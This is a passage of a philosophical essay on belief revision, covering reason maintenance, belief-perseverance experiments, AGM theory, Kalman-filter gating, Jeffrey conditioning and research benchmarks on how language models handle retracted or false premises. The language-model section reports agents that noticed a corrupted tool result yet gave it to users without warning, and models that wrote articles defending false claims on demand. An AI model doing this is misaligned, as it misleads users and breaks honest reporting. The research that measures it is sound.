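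In *The dynamics of belief systems*, the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (2011, first published in 1990) called it "intellectually extremely costly" to keep track of where beliefs come from. He thought the benefit was small because people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so nearly all beliefs adopted for reasons will remain justified whether or not we check.

He added that a reasoner might recover her reasons without having recorded them, if she ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. If dropping "the vase is red" would make her drop "it will match" as well, then the first was a reason for the second.

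Doyle answered both men in 1992. He replied to Harman that the rule "keep believing it unless something counts against it" is itself a reason, so a record can contain it. We can give each belief an extra justification with an empty IN-list and one entry on its OUT-list, "someone has directly challenged this". The program will then keep beliefs just as Harman recommends.

He replied that Gärdenfors had neither estimated how much work it takes to maintain the records nor compared it with the work his own ranking requires. If every justification has an empty OUT-list, the time needed to update the labels grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. With nonempty OUT-lists, it can grow exponentially. A ranking that carried the same information would have to change whenever the reasoner drew a new inference, so keeping it up to date should take about as much work. Gärdenfors's ranking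 also loses information when a belief has two independent reasons. Suppose the shopper expects a match both because of the vase's look and because of her sister's vase. Dropping either reason alone leaves the belief in place, so by Gärdenfors's test neither was a reason for it.

Doyle also pointed out that a program can store its reasons but consult them only when that seems worth the trouble, or when someone asks for an explanation. He thought the foundations and coherence theories differ less than their supporters supposed. Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, later showed that they are mathematically equivalent.

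Doyle's replies are convincing about programs, but Harman's first premise is about human memory, and Doyle grants that his system is a poor model of how people think. If Karen has forgotten what she inferred from the test, a theorem that the two theories can represent the same changes of belief doesn't help her find those conclusions.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note in each pair. They told some students that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10. The researchers then admitted that they had invented the scores and assigned them at random. Students who had been given the high score still estimated that they had really done better than those given the low one did.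 In a second experiment, observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the admission, made the same mistake about the students.

One explanation is that the students had already thought of further reasons. Someone who hears that she got 24 right may remember how well she understood a troubled friend, and the experimenters' admission gives her no reason to doubt that memory. A later study by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) supports this. They gave people two invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Many still believed the suggested link after learning that the cases were fictitious, and the effect was stronger among those who had written down an explanation of why it might be true.

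In another experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of news messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as why there had been so much smoke, many readers still mentioned the paint and gas, including readers who remembered the correction. They did so less often if the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. Doyle's system would have relabelled every conclusion that depended on the paint. The readers seem to have kept using the paint and gas because they had nothing else to explain the smoke.

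Psychologists disagree about how large the effect is. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections left a small effect of the false claim, a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found that an effect of between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations remained. The two analyses pooled different sets of experiments, so the average effect probably depends a good deal on the materials. In a larger analysis from 2023, Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 74 reports on false claims about science, with 60,861 participants. Corrections shifted beliefs by 0.19 standard deviations on average, but the margin of error included zero. Many of these claims were about real, familiar topics, such as vaccines, on which people have other beliefs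 that support the false one.

Scientists write down their sources, which should make withdrawn evidence easier to trace, but they often cite retracted papers without acknowledging the retraction. When a journal retracts a paper, it announces that nobody should rely on the findings. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 722 of them, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged the retraction. Some of the others will have cited the paper for a point that the retraction didn't affect, so not all of them relied on a false result.

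The journalist Charles Piller investigated a more notorious case for *Science* in 2021. In June 2020 two leading medical journals had retracted papers on Covid-19 patients because nobody could verify the data, which came from a company called Surgisphere. The retractions made headlines around the world, but when Piller checked 200 later articles that cited the papers, more than half used them to support a scientific point without mentioning the retraction. Some of the authors had presumably finished writing before the retractions, but they or their editors could have checked the references again before publication.

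Many of these scientists had probably never heard of the retraction, so they needed a way of getting the news. Ross's students, by contrast, had just heard that their scores were invented, and they still didn't fully adjust.

### May Harman argue from what people do?

Harman took the experiments with false scores as evidence that people don't keep track of their reasons. On his reading, the students didn't realise that the false score was their only reason for thinking themselves good or bad at the task. This is hard to believe, because the task was new to them and they learned their scores and heard the truth about them within one session. If they had come up with new reasons in the meantime, as the firefighter study suggests, then they failed to notice, rather than forgot, that they would never have thought of those reasons, or found them convincing, without the false score.

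What people do doesn't settle what they ought to do. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, made a similar complaint about Nelson Goodman's suggestion that a rule of inductive inference is justified if it fits the inferences people accept. They replied that experiments had shown his assumptions about how people infer to be false. Many people believe, for example, that a fair coin is more likely to land heads after a run of tails. This rule fits their practice, but it is still a bad rule. Holding on to a belief after learning that its evidence was invented may be just as common and just as bad.

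Harman can use psychological findings more modestly, by appealing to the principle that nobody ought to do what she can't. If people can't remember the reasons for all their beliefs, they have no duty to remember them, and it would be harsh to require them to give up every belief whose reasons they have forgotten. It would also be a bad policy. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the beliefs whose source the shopper has forgotten rests on discredited evidence. If she dropped them all, she would lose 199 sound beliefs for each bad one.

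But this argument covers only what people can't do, and the experiments don't show that the students couldn't have done better. In their second experiment, Ross and his colleagues gave some students a fuller explanation, including how beliefs can outlast their evidence. This generally removed the students' false impressions of themselves. Since a few minutes' explanation made the difference, the students who hadn't received it were making an avoidable mistake.

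Harman's rule also seems to let people keep a belief because they have forgotten their evidence for it. A shopper who remembers that she saw the vase under the shop's lights has to give up "it is red" when she learns about the lamps a month later, but if she remembers only that the vase is red, she may keep her belief. Harman could answer that the forgetful shopper has less information, so we can't expect the same of her. That is fair if she has no idea where the belief came from, but she probably knows that she has only ever seen the vase in that shop, and can work out that her belief came from there. People can often reconstruct a reason that they didn't record. Someone who learns that a guidebook was largely invented, and who knows that she got most of her ideas about Lisbon from it, has good reason to doubt those ideas even if she can't trace any of them to a page.

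How practical it is to keep records also depends on who keeps them. The shopper would be absurd to note down the source of everything she believes about crockery. A hospital can easily keep the test behind each diagnosis, and a mistaken diagnosis does far more damage than a clashing vase. Scientists already list their sources, and since 2019 the reference manager Zotero has warned its users when a journal retracts a paper in their libraries. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, though that is only a few in every thousand, so Gärdenfors was right that people seldom have to withdraw a justification. But other scientists may have cited each of those papers many times, and a list of references doesn't show which of an author's conclusions depended on which source, so a scientist who receives the warning still has to work that out for herself.

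## Should a reasoning system accept whatever its latest input says?

Doyle's records show which conclusions rested on a piece of evidence, but not whether that evidence should be withdrawn. The assistant who mentioned red lamps might have been joking, and a journal can retract a paper by mistake. A reasoner who believes every new report will always side with whoever spoke last. If she may reject reports, she needs a rule for when to do so, and a bad rule can make her reject evidence she needs.

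### The success postulate

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. Two of them had previously studied changes in legal codes, where a new statute normally overrides an old one. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all its logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on this set.

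- *Expansion* adds a sentence, along with whatever now follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it.

We can define revision by a sentence as contraction by its negation followed by expansion by the sentence itself. If the shopper finds that the vase clashes with her tablecloth, she first contracts by "the vase matches", so she has to give up "the vase is red" or "anything red matches" or both. Then she adds "the vase doesn't match". A ranking of how *entrenched* her beliefs are determines what she gives up, but she accepts "the vase doesn't match" whatever the ranking. This is the *success postulate*, which requires that she believe a sentence after revising by it.

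The system therefore accepts the sentence without question when it arrives, but a later sentence that contradicts it can overturn it. If the assistant says that the vase is really white, the shopper believes him. If the manager then says that it's red, she believes the manager instead. Had they spoken in the opposite order, she would have believed the assistant. Even if ten customers backed the assistant up before the manager spoke, she would still believe the manager.

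Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for repeated revision. Under one of them, if a second input contradicts the first, the result is the same as if the first had never arrived, so the assistant's remark would not affect the final beliefs.

AGM also has a success postulate for contraction, which lets a reasoner remove any sentence except a logical truth. AGM therefore allows no unrevisable empirical premises.

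The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success, which requires accepting the new input, the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. If a misprinted label reads "red and not red", a shopper who accepts it has an inconsistent set of beliefs, from which every sentence follows. A defender of AGM can answer that the theory starts after someone has decided to accept the input. That's reasonable, but it leaves the decision outside the theory. Another answer is to revise only by safer sentences, such as "the assistant said that the vase is white", but that moves the decision about whether to believe the assistant into a default rule.

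### Refusing an input

Makinson himself proposed an alternative in 1997, called *screened revision*. The reasoner has a set of core beliefs and revises by an input only if it is consistent with them. She keeps all of her core beliefs when she revises.

Suppose a program monitors the temperature of a room, and one of its core beliefs is that the room is always between −30 and 60 degrees. It rejects a reading of 400, as it should if a wire has come loose. But during a fire the air near the ceiling can reach several hundred degrees, and the program will then reject correct readings. Makinson's abstract, which PhilArchive reproduces, describes the protected material as a priori, meaning not learned from experience. The formal system doesn't enforce this, though, so a programmer can protect any sentence.

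*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) generalised the idea and divided sentences into credible and incredible ones. The reasoner revises as in AGM if the input is credible, and otherwise leaves her beliefs unchanged.

On one approach, a sentence is credible if the system's core beliefs don't rule it out. This test is rather blunt. Suppose a detective would believe an informant who said that one of the hundred guests took the necklace, but wouldn't believe him if he named a particular guest. Core beliefs can't give her both policies, because a core that ruled out each guest separately would also rule out "one of the guests took it". She can have both if she may mark sentences as credible one by one.

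This freedom conflicts with a requirement in AGM's full set of postulates. Suppose that learning one thing would leave a second thing open. The postulates then require the reasoner to believe, after hearing both in one sentence, whatever she would believe after learning the first and adding the second. Hansson and colleagues show how this requirement fails, using the example of a woman who has no view on whether Australia has a living tree of a species from the age of the dinosaurs.

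1. If someone tells her that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, she refuses to believe it, and her beliefs stay the same.
2. Those beliefs leave it open whether there is such a tree.
3. So by AGM's rule, if someone tells her "there is a living dinosaur and such a tree", she must come to believe in the tree.
4. But she can only accept a sentence whole or refuse it whole, so she has to accept the dinosaur too.

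Hansson and colleagues therefore apply the rule only where the reasoner would accept the first claim by itself. That seems a minor restriction. It's odder that she must now reject the claim about the tree just because the same sentence mentions a dinosaur. A later section of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes *selective revision*, which lets her accept part of what she hears.

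Another problem seems more serious. A refused input changes nothing, so the reasoner treats the tenth report exactly as she treated the first. In 1938 a trawler off South Africa caught a coelacanth, a fish that zoologists knew only from fossils and thought had died out with the dinosaurs. If a zoologist had made its extinction a core belief, he would have had to refuse this report and every later one. Kyburg's birdwatchers do better because they keep their reports of blue crows on record, and eventually there are too many to dismiss.

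One proposed remedy is *semi-revision*, in which the reasoner adds the input to her basic beliefs and then removes the least valuable of the conflicting sentences, which may be the input itself. Another is *improvement*, which makes a sentence more plausible to her without yet making her believe it, so that she will accept it more easily next time. Both seem better than a fixed list of sentences to reject as not credible, but someone still has to decide how much each report should count.

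### Percepts in OSCAR

In these theories the input is already a sentence. A machine with a camera first has to turn the camera's output into a sentence, and Pollock designed a program, OSCAR, that treats this step as part of reasoning. His chapter about OSCAR, *Perceiving and Reasoning About a Changing World*, uses *percept* for the last state in perception before any belief, such as the vase's looking red. In OSCAR, having a percept at a certain time is a defeasible reason to believe that things were then as they appeared.

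Pollock considered a different design, in which each percept automatically produces a belief. The program couldn't correct such a belief by reasoning, because it wouldn't have inferred it from anything. Since percepts can mislead, the belief would have to be about the program's own sensory input, and the program would then have to infer facts about the vase from it. Pollock thought that people rarely form beliefs about their own experiences when they look at things, and that for a machine the extra layer would be a waste of effort. In OSCAR a percept isn't a belief that the program could accept or reject, so the program only has to decide whether to draw a conclusion from it.

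Sellars would have asked how a state that isn't a judgment could support one. Pollock replied that a percept has the same content as the belief it supports, and that insisting reasoning only goes from belief to belief is a verbal quibble. That's a fair answer for a program, whose rules can take any kind of state as input, but it's less clear that it explains why a person's experience justifies her beliefs.

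If the vase looks red at noon and white at one o'clock, the undated conclusions "it is red" and "it is white" would defeat each other, and OSCAR would believe neither. The dated conclusions "it was red at noon" and "it was white at one" are compatible, since someone may have painted the vase in between.

OSCAR can also give a percept less weight without ignoring it. Suppose 95 percent of the things that look red to it are red. Pollock measures the strength of a reason on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95 percent corresponds to 2 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.9. If OSCAR learns that its camera has a pink filter, through which only 70 percent of red-looking things are red, it replaces the original reason with one of strength 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4. If the figure were 50 percent or lower, the percept would give OSCAR no reason to believe that the thing is red.

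Applying this rule in OSCAR requires a way to select which circumstances to consider. Pollock imagines a man who was born in the first second of the twentieth century and isn't wearing rose-coloured glasses. He fits the description "was born in that second or is wearing rose-coloured glasses". Nearly everybody who fits it does so because of the glasses, so things that look red to them often aren't red. This would wrongly defeat the man's reason for thinking that a rose is red. Pollock excludes such descriptions by requiring the circumstances to be "projectible", but he admits that there is no generally accepted theory of which ones are.

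### A gate for a thermometer

Engineers who track things like temperatures and aircraft often use a *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter predicts the next reading, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual reading. It moves further when the prediction is less certain or the sensor is more accurate. Many engineers add a *gate*, which rejects readings too far from the prediction.

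Suppose the filter predicts 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the thermometer's errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5. The thermometer reads 25.

1. The reading is 5 degrees from the prediction, and 5² = 25.
2. The variance of this difference is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 25 / 0.5 = 50.
4. If the errors follow bell curves of the stated widths, this ratio is below 3.84 about 95 percent of the time. Since 50 is far above 3.84, the gate rejects the reading.

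With these figures, readings between about 18.6 and 21.4 pass the gate. Without a gate, the filter would have moved its estimate to 22.5, halfway between the prediction and the reading, and reduced its standard deviation to 0.35. The estimate would have had less uncertainty than before, even though neither the prediction nor the thermometer supported that temperature.

The program logs the reading but doesn't accept it as correct, and keeps its estimate at 20 degrees. The log entry is a settled premise, like the entries in the birdwatchers' notebooks.

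A gate that rejects readings too far from the expected value will sometimes reject good ones. With a 95 percent limit, a thermometer that takes a good reading every minute will have about 72 of them rejected each day. The gate also can't tell a broken thermometer from a sudden change in the room. If someone has lit a stove and the room really is at 25 degrees, the gate rejects a correct reading.

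What happens next depends on how much drift the engineer has allowed for. If she has set the filter to expect temperature drift with a standard deviation of 0.5 between readings, the variance of its prediction grows by 0.25 each time it rejects a reading. It will reject 25 readings of 25 degrees in a row, accept the 26th, and jump to an estimate of 24.8. If she has allowed for no drift, it will reject these readings forever, like the program with the core belief.

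The 25 rejected readings agreed with each other, but their agreement did not widen the filter's gate, the range of readings it accepts. The gate widened only because the filter's uncertainty grew over time. An engineer can add a rule that restarts the filter when several rejected readings agree. However, a stuck thermometer also gives readings that agree, so one reading from a second thermometer would be better evidence than another 25 from the first.

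### Do language models drop the right conclusions?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, continues a text that may contain a user's premises, the user's later corrections and the model's own earlier answers. It has no gate to screen inputs and no list of beliefs, so researchers have to ask it questions to find out which inputs it accepts.

*Belief Revision* (2024) introduced an early benchmark, which added a premise that might undermine an earlier conclusion. Newer tests also take premises away. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) made small changes to logic puzzles and asked four small models the same question before and after. Qwen3-1.7B answered 67 percent of the questions correctly at first and 47 percent after the change. It failed every case in which Dhanda removed a supporting premise or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, got the removals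 right, but only because it answered "uncertain" to everything after the change. Dhanda used only 20 or 30 puzzles per model, so the percentages are rough.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, ran a much larger test on ten open-weight models. In their simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. If B has both priority and the highest score, the model chooses B. When the user then withdraws "B has priority" and asks again, the correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other versions another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. The table gives the models' average accuracy when they answered without writing out any reasoning.

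| Task | Before the withdrawal | After it, when the answer should stay the same | After it, when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Keeping track of a changing situation | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

On the first task, the models tended to give up the conclusion along with the premise, even when something else supported the conclusion. Qwen3-14B was right every time the answer should have changed, but only 17 percent of the time when it should have stayed the same. Doyle's program would have kept B because it would have recorded the score as a second justification.

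When the models wrote a brief explanation first, their accuracy rose to 74.5 percent in the cases where B should stay, compared with 91.8 percent in the others. In some explanations, they treated the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as if it disqualified the candidate. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average when the answer should stay the same. Training them on the candidate task raised their accuracy on it to about 99 percent, but improved the corresponding cases in the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average. They may have learned the pattern of the task rather than how to reconsider evidence.

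Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found the opposite mistake. They gave nine models rules about things with invented names, such as "Kitylu", so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read about real things. Each turn of the conversation added a fact, and the model had to say whether a conclusion still held. In the tests of default rules, when a new fact defeated a conclusion GPT-5.1 believed, the model changed its answer correctly only 3.5 percent of the time. When the new fact supported the conclusion, it was right about 97 percent of the time. In tests of which properties a thing inherits from its category, the gap between these two rates was only 25 points.

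Some models keep conclusions they should drop, and others drop conclusions they should keep. The wording may explain part of the difference. "Withdraw 'B has priority'" sounds like a hint that B is wrong, whereas a new fact about Kitylus doesn't sound like a request to change anything. If so, neither group of models was reliably checking what the remaining premises supported.

The results may be weak evidence about the best current models. In Sadhu and colleagues' default-rule tests, Qwen3-32B scored 67 points higher with supporting facts than with defeating ones, but only 1 point higher when it could reason at length before answering, as newer models usually do.

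### Do they question a false premise?

A user may also start from a false premise. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, put errors into 1,200 mathematics problems. In one, 10 percent of a library's books are in German, and a few sentences later 20 percent are. The 15 models tested, which are now old, pointed out the error in only 4 to 40.5 percent of the problems. When told to check the premises, they found it in 53.5 to 77.9 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4 to 74 percent, so it could find most of the errors but seldom mentioned them unless asked.

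Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, asked models about roughly 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They asked about each claim at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 percent at the last level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim, and found that the model had expressed doubts in its reasoning in 57 percent of them.

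The rates vary a good deal between models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69 percent of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. That was over 40 percentage points more than comparable small models.

Language models also take inputs from tools and sensors when they work as *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a location record placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which would require a speed of at least 42 km/h. Some agents suggested that the person was "likely in transit". Gemini 3 Flash used a tool that checked only the times, and reported that the record was in order. A simple check on walking speed would have rejected one of the entries. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) shows that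 agents can do worse with persistently misleading tools than with no tool feedback at all.

Agents don't always believe their instruments, however. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes models that favoured users' claims over sensor data, even though the researchers had made sure the sensors were right. Distrusting the sensors might have been sensible, since sensors do fail. The researchers reply that a model that doubted sensors should doubt them in any format, but these models failed specifically on numerical data, so they were ignoring the readings rather than weighing them.

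Agents sometimes notice a problem and carry on anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that questioned a corrupted result and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the corrupted one without a warning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs on long tasks. In 68 of them (72 percent), something in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the failure showed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19. When they did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Since these were all failed runs, the figures don't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

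### Answers and beliefs

These tests measure a model's answers, and it is hard to infer its beliefs from them. In Sadhu and colleagues' default-rule tests, GPT-5-mini was asked two questions about each new fact. When a fact defeated a conclusion it had accepted, the model correctly said that the fact weakened the conclusion 95 percent of the time, but it revised the conclusion only 20 percent of the time. We can't tell from these scores whether it believed the conclusion, knew better, or had no settled view.

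The order of the questions also matters. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the question about the effect of the new fact fell from 97 to 26 percent when that question came first. If a person's answers changed this much with the order of the questions, we would hesitate to say that either set showed what she thought.

A model may also say something false because the user asked for it. A model that writes an article defending a false claim when a user demands one has done something harmful, but it may not believe the claim, just as a ghostwriter may not. The results for the last level of insistence are therefore better evidence of what the models will do for a user than of what they accept.

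Some researchers measure the model's internal states instead. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. When asked whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84, so it rated most of both as sound. Measurements of the models' internal states separated the two kinds of question better than any of the models' answers did. This shows that the information is somewhere in the model, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, the thermometer's log contains 25 readings which suggest that someone has lit a stove, while the filter's estimate stays at 20.

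Park and colleagues faced a similar problem. They blocked a model's access to the original evidence or to its own earlier answer to find out which it was relying on, but the results varied too much between models and tasks to tell. A withdrawn sentence also remains in the text that the model is continuing, so the model has to disregard it. They suggest that it might help to keep an explicit record of the current facts, and what depends on them, in an external memory. Anyone could then check which premises were in the record, though not whether the model had used them in its answer.

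## Can a reasoner learn from experience without becoming certain of anything?

The filter that tracks a room's temperature never becomes certain of the temperature, since each reading it accepts only moves its estimate part of the way. But it does take for granted what the thermometer read. Bayesians, who represent a person's beliefs as probabilities, usually describe learning in the same way: some evidence becomes certain, and every other belief adjusts to it. Their rule is *conditionalization*. On learning E, and nothing more, a person should give each hypothesis H the probability it previously had given E:

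P_new(H) = P_old(H|E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

Suppose the shopper takes "the vase is red" as her evidence E.

1. The old probability of E given E is 1, so the new probability of E is 1.
2. That leaves a probability of 0 for E's being false. So for any later evidence F, "E and F" is exactly as probable as F alone.
3. The probability of E given F is therefore P(F) / P(F), which is 1.
4. So when she conditionalizes on F, E keeps its probability of 1, whatever F is.

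F could be that the vase looks white at the window, or that the assistant admits it is white. She would have to conclude that the window is odd and the assistant is lying. Her judgment about the vase was never incorrigible, because good evidence against it was easy to find, but she can no longer respond to that evidence. If she had started from the safer "it looked red to me", she would be unable to give that up instead, even after remembering that she had looked at forty vases that afternoon. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Quitting Certainties* calls this "a sort of dogmatism" and separates two commitments behind it, that anyone who learns must acquire certainties and that they must then keep them.

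Step 3 works only if F had a probability above 0, since otherwise we divide by 0. Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability covers many cases where F had probability 0, and someone who uses it can lose a certainty, for example when a laboratory corrects a reading of exactly 25 degrees to exactly 26. This doesn't help the shopper with the lamps, because she always thought there was some chance that a shop would have red ones.

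### Cloth by candlelight

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey described someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green, but he allows that it could be blue or even violet. He hasn't learned that it is green, and Jeffrey doubted that there had to be some other sentence that expressed exactly what he had learned. The look changes his probabilities for the three colours. He also has a view about how likely the cloth is to sell the next day, given each colour.

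| Colour | Probability before the look | Probability after it | Chance of a sale if the cloth is this colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before the look, the probability of a sale was 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it was 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. It fell because violet cloth sells best and the look made it less likely that this cloth is violet.

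Jeffrey's rule is to do the same sum for every other belief. The sum uses the rule of total probability, with the new probabilities of the colours in place of the old ones. C. I. Lewis should have used the rule of total probability for his chains of evidence. Jeffrey's rule requires *rigidity*, which means that the look changes his mind only about the colour, so the chance of a sale *given* each colour stays the same. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one colour gets a probability of 1.

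Since no colour has a probability of 0 or 1, a later look can reverse the change. If the cloth looks violet in the morning light, and he gives violet 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the probability of a sale rises to 0.76. If he had conditionalized on "the cloth is green", violet would have had a probability of 0, and seeing the cloth in daylight couldn't have raised it.

### Where do the new numbers come from?

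Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain why the glimpse should raise the probability of green to 0.7 rather than to 0.5 or 0.99. Schwarz (2018) reports in *Imaginary Foundations* that Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. Carnap had considered a similar rule and given it up because he couldn't solve the problem.

Without a solution to the input problem, Jeffrey conditioning permits any change of mind. In Schwarz's blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, someone looks at some tea leaves and becomes convinced that the stock market will crash. He can describe this as a Jeffrey update by listing every complete way the world could be and giving each the probability he ended up with. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism*, attributes to Jeffrey the view that experience changes these probabilities through involuntary processes that are neither rational nor irrational.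 Weisberg objects that someone who smells strawberries and becomes more confident in Marxism is surely making a mistake. Schwarz, however, reads Jeffrey as accepting that some responses to experience are wrong.

Assigning fixed new probabilities to each kind of glimpse can erase what a reasoner already knew. Suppose the man had read "violet" on the cloth's label before he saw it. If this kind of glimpse always set the probability of violet to 0.05, he would lose what he had learned from the label.

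In 1978 Hartry Field proposed that an experience should instead fix how far the odds *move*. This also seemed to solve a puzzle about order. Suppose one look sets the probability of red at 0.8 and a second look sets it at 0.9. The person ends at 0.9, but would end at 0.8 if the numbers came in the opposite order, and the order of two looks seemingly shouldn't matter. Marc Lange pointed out that swapping the numbers isn't the same as swapping the looks. In his example, someone who sees a jellybean in dim light starts with a probability of 0.1 that it is red.

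- The first look takes the odds from 9 to 1 against red to 4 to 1 in favour, which multiplies the odds in favour by 36.
- The second look takes them from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, which multiplies them by 2.25.
- If the looks had come the other way round, and kept these strengths, the probability would have gone from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.9.

On Field's proposal, the order of the evidence makes no difference. AI researchers face the same choice between specifying how probable a hypothesis becomes and specifying how strongly the evidence favours it. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) compares Jeffrey's rule, which takes the first approach, with Judea Pearl's method of "virtual evidence", which takes the second.

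Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's proposal can overcount repeated observations. Suppose a glimpse by candlelight raises the probability that a tablecloth is green from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. A second glimpse from the same spot should add almost nothing, since it is just like the first. But if it also multiplies the odds by 3.5, it raises the probability to 0.84, and after ten such glimpses the odds are more than 100,000 to 1.

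David Christensen raised another objection in 1992. Whether looking red is a good reason to think something is red depends on what else a person believes, for example about the light. But on Field's proposal, the only earlier belief that matters is how probable she thought it was that the thing was red. A shopper who knows about the red lamps would therefore gain as much confidence from the vase's look as one who doesn't, if both began equally confident that it was red.

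Weisberg argues that there is no better rule than Field's. He relies on Carl Wagner's 2002 theorem that, under mild conditions, two Jeffrey updates can give the same result in either order only if each multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders. So if it shouldn't matter whether the shopper sees the vase or notices the lamps first, the look of the vase must count as much when she already knows about the lamps as when she doesn't. Her rule therefore can't both take her background beliefs into account and give the same result whatever the order of her evidence.

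### Why the lamps make no difference

Weisberg traces this to a simpler problem that doesn't involve order. Before entering the shop, the shopper gives "the vase is red" a probability of 0.5 and "the lamps are red" a probability of 0.1, and she treats the two as unrelated. Seeing the vase raises the first probability to 0.95. Then the assistant mentions the red lamps. This is an undercutting defeater, so her probability that the vase is red should return to about 0.5.

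1. Before she looks, she gives red lamps a probability of 0.1 if the vase is red, and also 0.1 if it isn't.
2. If she uses Jeffrey's rule to update on the vase's colour, these two conditional probabilities stay the same, because of rigidity.
3. So after the look, she still thinks that red lamps are exactly as likely if the vase is red as if it isn't.
4. News that is equally likely either way can't change the probability that the vase is red.
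5. So when the assistant mentions the lamps, she is still 95 percent sure that the vase is red.

The table shows the numbers, along with one set of probabilities that would let her respond properly.

| Possibility | Before the look | After a Jeffrey update on colour | Probabilities that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red vase, red lamps | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Red vase, ordinary lamps | 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
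| Other colour, red lamps | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Other colour, ordinary lamps | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |

In the last two columns, the probability that the vase is red starts at 0.95. When she learns that the lamps are red, only the rows with red lamps remain. In the middle column, red is 19 times as probable as not red in those rows, so the probability that the vase is red is still 0.95. In the right-hand column, red and not red are equally probable in those rows, so it falls to 0.5.

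Jeffrey's rule works better when the reasoner already considered the evidence relevant. If the shopper finds a label reading "white glaze", she will become more confident that the vase is white, because she always thought such labels were more common on white vases.

She could also conditionalize on the weaker claim "it looks red to me." This solves the problem of the lamps. If everything looks red under the red lamps, and only red things do under ordinary ones, the probability that the vase will look red is 0.55. Given that it looks red, the probability that it is red is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. If she then learns about the lamps, that probability falls to 0.5, as it should. But she is now certain that the vase looked red to her. If she uses Jeffrey's rule to be a little less than certain of that, Weisberg's problem comes back with a different defeater. In his example, a neurology laboratory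 calls to say that she is a poor judge of her own colour experiences. If she thought beforehand that this had no bearing on how the vase would look, the same five steps show that the call can't change her mind.

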